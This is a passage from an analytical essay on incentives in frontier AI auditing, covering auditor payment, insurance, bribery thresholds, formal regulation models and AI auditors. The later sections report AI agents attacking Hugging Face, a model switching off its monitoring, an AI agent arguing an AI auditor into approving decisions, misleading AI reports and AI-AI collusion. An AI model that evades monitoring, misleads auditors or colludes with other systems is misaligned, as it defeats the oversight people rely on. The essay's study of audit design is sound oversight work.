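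In an essay from the same month, Amodei argues that the authorities should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, and he compares the system he wants to the FAA's regulation of aircraft. The comparison has limits, because the FAA relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the 737 MAX's certification. A power to block releases also gives the developer more to lose from a bad report, which makes the auditor's independence more important.

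### Paying auditors from a common fund

A common fund would make developers pay for audits without letting them reward or punish individual auditors. Anthropic favours something like this in the long term. Illinois can already charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, and the FRONTIER Act would charge them for its disclosure system. A legislature could extend such charges to cover auditors' fees.

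If eight developers each had to pay $10 million a year into a shared fund, it would have $80 million a year for audits, and no developer could reduce an auditor's income by withholding its share. A voluntary fund would protect auditors' independence less. If one developer gave half of the money, everyone running the fund would know that auditors could lose half of their work if that developer left.

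As in Gujarat, central payment would have to be combined with central selection of auditors. Whoever runs the fund would then decide which of the few qualified teams stay in business, so developers would have a reason to influence who runs it and how they choose auditors. Publishing each choice and the reasons for it would make that influence harder to exert.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

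The Institute for Law & AI considers it a conflict of interest for developers to hire their own certifiers and proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An IVO that approves a dangerous model may lose its licence, but an insurer would have to pay for the damage. The insurer would therefore have a financial reason to inspect the developer carefully, charge more for greater risks and refuse to cover the worst ones. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but an insurer that was lenient to win business would have to pay for part of any resulting damage.

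This incentive weakens if the damage exceeds what the insurer can pay. Suppose better safeguards would reduce the yearly chance of a disaster from 1.1% to 0.1%, and the insurer can pay at most $5 billion.

| Damage from the disaster | What the insurer pays | Yearly value of the safeguards to the insurer | Yearly value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
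| $5 billion | $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $50 million | $1 billion |

If the safeguards cost $80 million a year, the insurer would not offer a large enough discount to pay for them, even when they would prevent a $100 billion disaster, because it treats that disaster as a $5 billion one. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Insurance could work well for disasters near that threshold, but the worst ones would far exceed any insurer's capital.

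Competition between insurers can make this worse. At a 1.1% risk of a $100 billion disaster, an insurer with $5 billion to lose needs premiums of $55 million a year to cover its expected losses, while one with $500 million needs only $5.5 million. A developer looking for the cheapest policy would choose the insurer least able to pay. A law requiring insurance would therefore have to set a minimum level of cover and require checks that insurers have the money.

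American nuclear law addresses part of this problem by making reactor operators share one another's losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators buy private insurance for roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident. All operators share the losses above that, up to a total of about $16 billion, so each has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. AI developers in a similar pool might insist that a reckless rival accept a strict auditor, but they might also use inspections to learn its secrets or delay its products.

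Another approach is to make smaller accidents more expensive. The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts could award punitive damages when an accident came close to causing a disaster too large to insure. If a $100 million accident had a 1% chance of becoming a $100 billion one, a court could add $1 billion to the damages. An insurer with $5 billion could pay this, so it would have a reason to prevent the larger disaster too. The method works only if smaller accidents happen first and courts can estimate how close they came to becoming disasters.

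Insurers are also less useful for informing the public. An insurer that finds a fault wants the developer to fix it, but publishing the finding might lead to claims that the insurer would have to pay. Both companies could then prefer to keep the finding secret, much like an auditor and firm in a side deal. The law could reduce this risk by requiring insurers to send their inspection reports to the oversight body.

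Insurance and IVOs could also be combined by having the insurer choose and pay the IVO. The insurer would have little reason to choose a lenient IVO if it had to pay for most accidents. But it might skimp on testing for disasters that would bankrupt it anyway, just as it would skimp on the developer's safeguards against them.

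## Whether a certificate for a frontier AI system could be believed

A sceptic could argue that a certificate for a frontier AI system would tell the public almost nothing. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers choose and pay their auditors.
2. A delayed release costs a developer far more than an auditor can earn by being honest.
3. False certificates come to light late or never.
4. Reputation, a sense of mission, lawsuits and whistleblowers do not make up the difference.

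If all of this is true, a developer can get a certificate for a dangerous model. Readers who know this should be about as confident in a model's safety after seeing its certificate as they were before.

### Who chooses and pays

Developers don't always pay their auditors. METR relies on donors and turns down money from employees of frontier AI companies. A developer therefore can't cut METR's income after an unwelcome report, and METR would struggle to explain a secret payment if one came to light. Transluce also takes no fee for its work at OpenAI.

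The claim that developers choose their auditors is harder to dispute. METR and Transluce can work inside a company only with its permission, and the audit laws of 2026 normally let the developer choose the auditor. The main exception is the European Commission's power to appoint its own experts. An evaluator that refuses payment is harder to bribe, but it may still fear losing access to unreleased models.

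Organisations that rank AI models can have similar conflicts of interest. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate a market with six developers and an evaluator that can charge them for submissions and early access. In a small comparison, these fees changed market concentration in opposite directions depending on whether fixed rules or language models made the companies' decisions. The simulation therefore does not clearly predict what such fees would do.

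### What a delay costs and what an auditor earns

A developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for the largest developers, takes in about $14 million a day. It would need about five days to bring in the $71 million that METR raised in six months, and three days to bring in Vals AI's $40 million. The maximum fine in Illinois, $3 million, equals about five hours of revenue. The EU's maximum, 3% of turnover, would be $150 million, or eleven days of revenue.

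These comparisons exaggerate what is at stake in one audit, because a bad finding rarely stops all of a company's sales. A delay costs the developer only the extra revenue from the new model. If the model would have raised revenue by 10% and the finding delays it by three months, the developer loses $125 million, which is still more than METR raised.

But auditors mostly can't delay a release. Illinois requires a yearly report, but it doesn't require developers to pass an audit before releasing each new model. A bad report might lose a developer some customers and lead to a lawsuit, which could harm it much less than a three-month delay. The sceptic's premise is therefore weaker today than it would be if governments could block models that fail safety tests, as Amodei proposes.

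### How soon a false certificate would come to light

Some faults can show up much faster in popular AI systems than in heaters. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in ten million conversations. An evaluator that runs 100,000 test conversations has a 1% chance of seeing it. In a service with ten million conversations a day, it will happen about once a day, and some users will publish it. Serious incidents can also become public quickly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and outside investigators had reported on the attack by the autumn, while PIP's fraudulent implants stayed on the market for years.

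But an incident does not necessarily expose the auditor, who can claim to have made an honest mistake or say that the developer has changed the system since the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. If a developer uses a model only internally, there are no outside users to notice a fault. Waiting for incidents is also a poor way to catch false certificates if the first incident could be a catastrophe.

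Brundage and colleagues say that audits strict enough to rule out major deception by the developer are not yet possible. They recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with power to revoke accreditation. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) gives this proposal some theoretical support. In its model, whoever relies on an audit commits in advance to an amount of checking, and more checking makes the auditor work harder. A larger penalty for the auditor increases both effort and checking, because each check then has a stronger effect. However, the model covers effort, not bribes, and the leaks to KPMG showed that an auditor can learn a checker's plans.

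### Reputation, mission, lawsuits and whistleblowers

Frontier AI has few developers, but they may need audits for decades. An auditor that expects to work with all of them every year could lose a lot of future income if it were caught concealing a problem. Developers may also want an auditor that customers and governments believe. But long relationships make side deals easier to enforce, and an auditor with few clients can be badly hurt if one leaves. Having a few long-term clients therefore encourages an auditor to be honest only if dishonesty is likely to be exposed and a developer can't easily punish an honest report.

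Reputation also works only if readers know which auditors deserve a good one. In the model of *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), users can't sustain a market with safe AI unless they can tell conscientious regulators from those that cut corners. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate developers or watch the regulators. Commentators could help readers judge AI evaluators too, but they depend on leaks and published reports for much of what they know.

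Evaluators' motives are probably a better reason for trust. Many people who test frontier models took the job because they fear an AI catastrophe. A heater inspector who takes a bribe can avoid buying the heater, but an evaluator who hides a catastrophic risk may become one of its victims. Few evaluators seem likely to knowingly hide such a risk for money.

When findings are ambiguous, an evaluator who believes that continued access will help prevent a disaster may think it reasonable to soften a sentence to keep that access. The more important the mission, the easier this compromise is to justify. A strong fear of AI could also bias an evaluator towards exaggerating weak evidence of danger.

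Lawsuits are unlikely to deter an auditor from risking a disaster that would cost far more than it owns. They put more pressure on the developer, which can pay more and has internal documents that a court could order it to hand over. Whistleblowers may reveal such documents earlier. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed published their letter about a week later, so some employees will speak publicly, but the dismissals may discourage others from doing so.

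### An illustrative calculation

Nobody has measured the size of bribes, the chance of exposure or the discount factor for AI audits, so the following numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose a report of a serious fault would cost a developer $125 million, as in the three-month delay. The auditor has four developers as clients and makes a profit of $2 million a year on each. At a discount factor of 0.9, each client's future business is worth $18 million today, or $72 million for all four. If the auditor reports the fault, the developer will drop it. If someone exposes a cover-up, all four clients leave and the developer loses the $125 million after all. Half of any bribe is wasted.

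Let q be the chance of exposure. By staying silent, the auditor keeps business worth 18 but expects to lose 72 × q. The developer would pay up to 125 × (1 − q) for silence, half of which is worth something to the auditor. The auditor therefore reports the fault only if

72 × q ≥ 18 + 0.5 × 125 × (1 − q)

The auditor will speak up only if the chance of exposure is at least 60%. Below 25%, the auditor stays silent without a bribe, because keeping the client is worth more than the expected loss from exposure. Between 25% and 60%, the developer has to pay for that silence. At 40%, a bribe of about $22 million would be enough, and the developer would pay up to $75 million.

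| Change to the example | Chance of exposure below which the auditor stays silent for nothing | Chance of exposure above which the auditor is honest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 60% |
| The report would cost the developer $1.25 billion | 25% | 92% |
| The delay would last one month instead of three | 25% | 42% |
| The auditor loses a further $72 million if exposed | 12.5% | 39% |
| The developer pays a fine of $150 million if the cover-up is exposed | 25% | 38% |
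| The developer can't drop the auditor | Never | 46% |
| The auditor can't accept a bribe | 25% | 25% |

More patience would also help. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 would lower the threshold above which the auditor is honest from 60% to 47%. The developer has to be fined for the cover-up itself, because a fine for every fault that an auditor reports would make silence more valuable, as in Dietrich and colleagues' model.

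If the chance of exposure is 20%, none of these changes is enough on its own. Even if the auditor and the developer both pay the extra penalties and the developer can't drop the auditor, the chance of exposure has to exceed 22%. But if the auditor can't accept a bribe and the developer can't drop it, the auditor gains nothing by staying silent, however low the chance of exposure. METR's refusal of industry money would therefore be much more valuable if METR also had guaranteed access.

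How much a reader can trust a certificate also depends on how good the tests are. In the earlier example, 80% of products were safe, and an honest auditor passed 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. Suppose the same figures hold for AI systems, except that the tests miss half of the unsafe ones, and that half of auditors pass everything. Out of 1,000 systems, 780 safe ones and 150 unsafe ones would get a certificate. A certificate would then raise the reader's belief that a system is safe from 80% to only 84%. If every auditor were honest, that belief would rise to 88%.

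The sceptic's conclusion would be nearly right in this case, but it would not apply to refusals. Auditors would refuse a certificate to 20 safe systems and 50 unsafe ones, so a refusal would raise the chance that a system is unsafe from 20% to 71%. This assumes that developers can't take a refused system to another auditor and keep the refusal secret. Readers can reasonably trust a critical report more than a favourable one from the same evaluator, unless the evaluator has something to gain from criticism.

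### What formal work on AI regulation adds

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of private regulators like the one Clark and Hadfield proposed. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see its choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. In the main example, good tests cost a regulator 1 and detect an unsafe company 60% of the time. A regulator without them detects no unsafe companies.

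Suppose good tests cost a regulator 1, and the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company the regulator catches. Companies behave safely if their regulator has good tests, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent. Regulators learn not to invest in tests, and companies go back to being unsafe. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator 1.2 and taking the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. A regulator with good tests then deters unsafe behaviour and earns 0.2 after the cost of the tests, while a regulator without them misses unsafe behaviour and has to return the 1.2.

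Oversight bodies can pay for auditors' tests separately and still reward auditors for evidence of defects. The reward gives auditors a reason to report what they find, but it can't fund tests that deter everyone from breaking the rules, because auditors would then have no violations to report.

The recommended payment also works only if the government discovers what regulators miss. If it discovered half of the unsafe companies, a regulator without good tests would keep 0.6 on average, three times what a regulator with good tests earns. The government would have to discover at least 83% of them or pay more; with a payment of 2, slightly over half would be enough.

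Bova and colleagues do not model capture, but they expect a market with many private regulators to resist it better than a single public regulator would, because a company would find it hard to collude with most of them. But frontier AI has few evaluators, and a developer that can choose its own evaluator needs to win over only one. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that the reward for being first to market could outweigh anything the government offers. In their example, the winning company's prize is worth 100 for each period of development, compared with a government payment of 1.2.

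Safety can fall even when a certificate is truthful, if the standard is weak. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) considers a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Suppose that without regulation the first company raises safety to 6 and the specialist raises it to 10. A new rule requires the specialist's product to reach 9. The first company can now stop at 3, because it knows the specialist has to do the rest. The product ends up at 9 instead of 10, and an honest auditor certifies that it meets the standard.

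In their model, this happens only if the standard is no higher than the level the market would have reached anyway, and not if the rule applies only to the company that builds the general-purpose model. Suitable rules for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, does not find this backfiring effect. In Tsoy's model, several specialists compete and bargain over what they pay for the general-purpose model. Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues treat costs more simply and leave out competition and bargaining. But Tsoy's model covers common errors, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice, and not catastrophes. It also assumes a well-designed audit backed by large fines, which is what the sceptic doubts.

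A developer may be able to evade a rule without corrupting anyone. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) work out when a regulator can keep unsafe providers out of a market without excluding safe ones. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers a licence whose value depends on test results. Suppose the fee is 10, and the licence is worth 40 if the system passes a random test and nothing otherwise. A provider whose system passes 25% of the time expects a licence worth 10 on average, which only covers the fee, so it has no reason to enter. A provider whose system passes 60% of the time expects 24, so it enters.

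Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can design such licences only if the set of unacceptable results includes its own boundary and any random mixture of unacceptable systems is also unacceptable. A checklist often fails the second condition. Suppose a system needs at least 65% on both fairness and accuracy. One model scores 90% on fairness and 50% on accuracy, another scores the reverse, and both fail. A provider that sends each user to one of the two at random scores 70% on both measures and passes, although every user gets a model that fails on its own.

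The regulator can close this loophole by rejecting everything that looks like such a mixture, but it would then also reject an honest provider whose single model scores 70% on both. Auditors who can see inside the system could tell the two apart, which is a reason to let them do more than ask questions and record answers. That access would not help if the auditors had agreed to ignore the difference.

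Much of the formal work on AI audits leaves out collusion. For example, *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether companies have removed people's data from their AI systems, assumes a socially responsible auditor. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) includes an explicit bribe, but it concerns add-on skills for language models, not frontier models. In its model, auditors vote on whether a skill is malicious, earn a reward for agreeing with the consensus, and lose staked money if they vote wrongly. Honest voting is the only stable strategy if most auditors are honest and the penalty is larger than the bribe.

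That condition would be hard to meet for frontier AI. With a 20% chance of exposure, the developer in the example would pay up to $100 million for silence, so each auditor would have to stake more than METR raised in six months.

### Findings that depend on judgement

Many findings about frontier AI are soft information. A record of a model switching off its monitoring is fairly hard evidence, especially if others can repeat the test on the same version. But how likely the model is to do this outside the test is a judgement. An auditor can shade that judgement in the firm's favour without hiding any evidence, and it would be very hard to prove afterwards that the auditor was dishonest. The chance of exposure may then be well below 25%, the level at which the auditor in the illustration stays silent without being paid to.

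Baliga's remedy of questioning the auditor and the firm separately helps little with such judgements. Published predictions from evaluators that later events could contradict, such as how many serious incidents they expect in the next six months, would be more useful. A single wrong prediction would prove little, but an evaluator that was too optimistic about the same developer year after year would lose credibility.

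Test scores can be weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Dave and colleagues simulate what happens if evaluators keep their questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. Secrecy narrows the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests but widens it on the other three. On a simulated test of clinical reasoning, the secret questions put more weight on general reasoning and less on medical knowledge. The developers' models were already good at general reasoning, so their scores rose even though they had not become more useful. Dave and colleagues chose which skills each test rewards, and they have not checked whether real tests have the same problem.

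### AI systems as auditors

Evaluators already use AI systems to examine evidence, as METR and Redwood Research did after the attack on Hugging Face. An AI auditor has no career to protect and can't spend a bribe, but it may give too much weight to the developer's explanation of the evidence.

Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a 2026 experiment with 150 cases, in which one AI system acted for a company and another audited its decisions. The cases concerned purchases, exceptions to access rules, and whether a company had properly disclosed a model's weaknesses. In each case, the evidence fell slightly short of what the policy required. The auditor first reached a private verdict. In most versions, the company's agent then responded, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

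In 12% of cases, the auditor first objected and then approved the decision even though the agent supplied no new evidence. In one example, a model performed poorly for some small-business customers. The agent admitted that the evidence was incomplete but argued for approval with a disclosure and further tests later. The auditor accepted, treating a missing requirement as a caveat. In the 25 cases where the agent could not respond, the auditor never wrongly approved a decision.

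Reminding the auditor to stay independent, and not to treat confidence or a polished explanation as evidence, reduced these reversals to 4%. The remaining failures all concerned the disclosure of models' weaknesses. They were concentrated in cases where the auditor had the raw evidence and the agent could see the auditor's full reasoning, including the exact objection to answer.

The experiment is small and its cases were deliberately borderline, so the rates do not predict how often AI auditors would fail in ordinary work. Chance could also explain some of the difference between the versions. If the true rate of wrongful approval were 12% whether or not the agent could respond, a set of 25 cases would have no wrongful approvals about 4% of the time.

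Developers should be able to respond to an auditor's findings, because auditors make mistakes that developers can correct. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured way to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Strange Loop Canon suggests a stricter rule. An auditor that has found a requirement unmet could approve the decision only if new evidence shows that the requirement is met, or if the auditor explains why it no longer applies. The post acknowledges that this may be too rigid, since a better argument about the same facts can justify changing a verdict.

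Because an audit by an AI costs little to repeat, an oversight body could also run the auditor on the same file with and without the developer's response, and ask a person to review every case where the verdict changes. This would be a kind of back-check for judgements, which are hard to check when only people make them. It would not reveal a fault that the auditor misses both times, or evidence that the developer left out of the file.

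Such checks do not have to catch every false report. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models an AI agent that gains V if an auditor accepts a misleading report and loses L if the auditor detects it. If honest and misleading reports cost the same to prepare, misreporting does not pay when

chance of detection ≥ V / (V + L)

If an AI agent gains 100 when its misleading report is accepted and loses 300 when the report is detected, detecting one such report in four is enough to remove the expected gain. But an AI agent is hard to penalize because it can't pay a fine. The penalty would have to fall on the company that runs it or be something the agent's training has taught it to avoid.

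An AI auditor might also collude with the system it examines, perhaps more easily if one developer built both. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes most research on collusion between AI systems as speculative or limited to simple settings, and calls for tests in situations where safety is at stake. Until such tests exist, an oversight body would be safer using an auditor built by a developer other than the one being examined, and making sure people can still check the auditor's work.
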